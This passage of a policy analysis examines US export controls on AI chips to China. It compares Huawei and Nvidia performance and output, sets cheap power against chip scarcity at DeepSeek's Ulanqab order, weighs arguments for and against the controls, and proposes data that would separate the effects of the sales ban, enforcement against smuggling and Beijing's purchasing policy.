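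Huawei's chips can also perform worse than their specifications suggest. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, the 910C has about 79% of the H100's speed on paper, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performs only 60% as well. McGuire also notes that, on Huawei's own schedule, none of its chips will surpass the H200 before the end of 2027. By then he expects Nvidia's best chip to be seventeen times as powerful as Huawei's, up from five times in late 2025.

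The TPP figures for the 910C and 950DT don't support a Huawei vice president's claim, reported by TrendForce (2026), that the company releases a new generation every year and doubles computing performance each time, though Huawei may be using another measure. Huawei did bring forward the 950DT's planned launch on its own cloud from the fourth quarter of 2026 to August.

The gap in output is even wider. McGuire's estimates and forecasts, made in December 2025, are in numbers of chips:

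| Company | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |

Even in the high case, Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the middle case, its 2026 output would match the computing power of about 650,000 H100s. The H200s in Hong Kong have nearly the same combined computing power, so Beijing is holding back the equivalent of roughly a year of Huawei's production.

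Some of Huawei's earlier chips also used the dies that its shell companies bought from TSMC. McGuire estimates that there were nearly three million of these dies and thinks most or even all 910B and 910C chips may contain them. If so, Huawei's past sales are a poor guide to how many chips Chinese factories can make.

These limits are a reason to doubt large claims about Chinese clusters. The Chinese AI developer Z.ai has reportedly switched on a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips (Hsiao, 2026, *China's Z.ai reportedly powers up 1GW data center*). A full gigawatt of computing could run about 700,000 Huawei 910Cs, well above McGuire's middle estimate of Huawei's entire 2025 output. Z.ai may also use chips from other Chinese companies, but the site is probably far from full.

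### What cheap power can make up for

A 910C needs about twice as much electricity as a B200 for the same computing speed. If power in Ulanqab costs half as much as in an eastern city, the two electricity bills come out almost equal:

- The 910C uses 1.80 kilowatts per H100e. With a 20% overhead for cooling, that is about 18,900 kWh a year, which costs about 6,200 yuan at 0.33 yuan per kWh.
- The B200 uses 0.89 kilowatts per H100e, or about 9,400 kWh a year, which also costs about 6,200 yuan at an eastern price of 0.66 yuan.

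The chips cost far more than the electricity, so using twice the power raises the total cost only moderately, even without a discount. Local subsidies reduce the bill further, although Ulanqab's advertised prices may already include some of them.

Cheap power lowers the cost of running chips but does not increase their supply. If Huawei can deliver only 160,000 chips to a site that could power 700,000, the rest of the site would stay empty even if electricity were free. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) describes China and the United States as having opposite problems, since American companies have the most advanced chips but too little power for expected demand.

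Lower bills can help the chip supply indirectly by making it worthwhile to keep old, inefficient chips running longer and by encouraging orders that help Huawei pay for more production. Neither effect will quickly relieve a shortage of memory or factory capacity.

### The case for stricter enforcement

McGuire cites Huawei's weakness as evidence that the controls work, and argues that Washington should keep them. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint. By McGuire's figures, American cloud companies spend seven times as much as their Chinese rivals on AI data centres, mainly because the Chinese companies cannot get enough chips.

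The Chinese developer Z.ai has had trouble developing GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November 2026, as overseas computing became harder to obtain. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it can no longer rent chips abroad. The Korean news site inews24 reported both in 정 (2026), *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*.

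The same article cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Chinese companies will have computing power equal to 4.6 million H100s at the end of 2026, with about 24% of it rented abroad and 22% coming from smuggled chips. These estimates suggest that stricter enforcement could make a large difference. Before the new rule on renting, the think tank expected rented computing to grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. In McGuire's middle case, everything Huawei makes in 2027 would replace only a little more than half of that growth.

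Supporters of the controls also oppose lawful sales. Mast warned in January that if Nvidia sold its chips freely to China's Communist Party, the party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race", as quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could otherwise make in any year before 2028 or 2029. That scenario has not happened. Nvidia and AMD asked to sell slightly more than three million chips, but BIS approved about a quarter of them and Beijing kept most of those out.

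The think tank FDD considers even small sales a serious risk (*Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers*, 2026). This view has some support, since 10,000 H200s running at 40% of full speed could complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about a month. Several Chinese companies have reportedly received that many chips. However, leading developers reached this scale in 2023, so buying that many would not by itself close the gap with current American models.

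Opponents can argue that Beijing is partly responsible for scarcity in China, because it refused chips that its own companies wanted. McGuire anticipated this argument in December 2025, when he called Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 a probable negotiating tactic to get better chips. H200s have since become available and Beijing has still withheld most of them, which makes a lasting preference for Chinese chips more likely, though Beijing could still be bargaining for Blackwells.

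### The case against the controls

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that American chips should remain the basis of China's AI industry. He said it would be a "horrible outcome" for America if DeepSeek ran its models on Huawei's chips. Each model that Chinese engineers adapt to Huawei's hardware adds to the software that does not need CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. McGuire reports that the Trump administration approved H200 sales partly because it feared Huawei as a competitor.

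DeepSeek's V4 supports Huang's prediction. DeepSeek tuned the model for Huawei's chips, and large orders followed. The November 2026 rule may strengthen the trend. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that Chinese chip designers are turning to suppliers at home, but it also cites people in the industry who say the rule could disrupt China's chip supply in the short term. The controls may therefore strengthen Chinese chipmakers over a decade while limiting what Chinese AI developers can do next year, and how one judges the policy depends heavily on which period matters more.

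Nvidia's lost sales are easier to measure, but their cause is disputed. The company said in 2025 that its share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero since 2022. In 2026, however, it sold billions of dollars' worth of licensed chips and received large orders for weaker cards. The H200s in Hong Kong would be worth about $22 billion at the year-earlier price, and it is Beijing that is keeping them out. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had already said that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to a note in Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*.

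Nvidia could answer that Beijing would be less determined to replace American chips if Washington had never cut off the supply. The company's lost market share would then be a delayed effect of the controls, even where a Chinese official made the final decision. This argument is plausible, but relaxing the controls now might not reverse the loss.

Critics also say that Chinese companies get access to restricted chips despite the controls. Nvidia is badly placed to make this argument, because it long denied that diversion was widespread. If the Institute for Progress is right, nearly half of China's AI computing comes from smuggled or rented chips, which is a poor result for rules meant to prevent this. McGuire's side can use the same number to call for better enforcement. Smuggling and rentals would justify abandoning the controls only if stopping them were impossible or too expensive, and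 Washington began restricting rentals only in November 2026.

### Separating three causes

At least three policies affect what happens in Chinese data centres, though both sides tend to attribute everything to "the controls". The American sales ban stops lawful purchases of certain chips. Enforcement against smuggling makes it riskier and more expensive to get those chips anyway. China's purchasing policy blocks or discourages purchases of foreign chips, including some that Washington allows.

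DeepSeek's order for Ulanqab closely fits the first and third policies. The American ban means DeepSeek cannot lawfully buy Blackwells. Beijing restricts the H200 and wants companies to use Chinese chips for inference, as DeepSeek intends to do with the 950DT. DeepSeek might have made the same choice if smuggling were easy, so the order is not evidence that enforcement against smuggling has worked.

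An H200 server sold for more than 6 million yuan in China at the end of October 2026, about three times its price a year earlier. A stricter American ban cannot explain the increase, because Washington went from barring the chip to licensing it over that year. Beijing's import limits and growing demand are better explanations, and action against smugglers may have contributed.

Blackwell servers cost even more, at over 20 million yuan each. If such a server holds eight chips, the price per chip is about eight times the value Megaspeed declared for its Malaysian imports. The difference suggests that the ban and its enforcement make Blackwells scarce in China, though one price is not enough to separate their effects.

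Better data could distinguish the causes:

| Policy | Useful data |
|---|---|
| American sales ban | The same companies' purchases before and after Washington bans or allows a chip, while Beijing's import rules stay the same |
| Enforcement against smuggling | Monthly prices and quantities of Blackwell servers in China and abroad, before and after arrests or new inspections |
| China's purchasing policy | Import applications that Beijing approved and refused, and the chips in state-funded and private data centres |

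Enforcement should raise Blackwell chip prices in China and reduce sales. If Beijing discouraged buyers instead, both prices and sales should fall. A researcher therefore needs data on sales as well as prices, and must allow for other influences, such as a worldwide memory shortage.

Another useful comparison is between state-funded projects just below and just above Beijing's 30% completion threshold. Projects that were 28% and 32% complete in autumn 2025 faced the same American restrictions, but only those below 30% automatically had to give up foreign chips. If the two groups were otherwise similar, a difference in the chips they later installed would probably be due to Beijing's rule. Chinese regulators have the records for this comparison but have not published them.

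Beijing could also provide a test by letting the H200s in Hong Kong into the mainland. A drop in Chinese companies' orders for Huawei's chips would then show that some of Huawei's sales had depended on import limits. If orders did not fall, the companies either still could not get enough computing power or had come to prefer a Chinese supplier.
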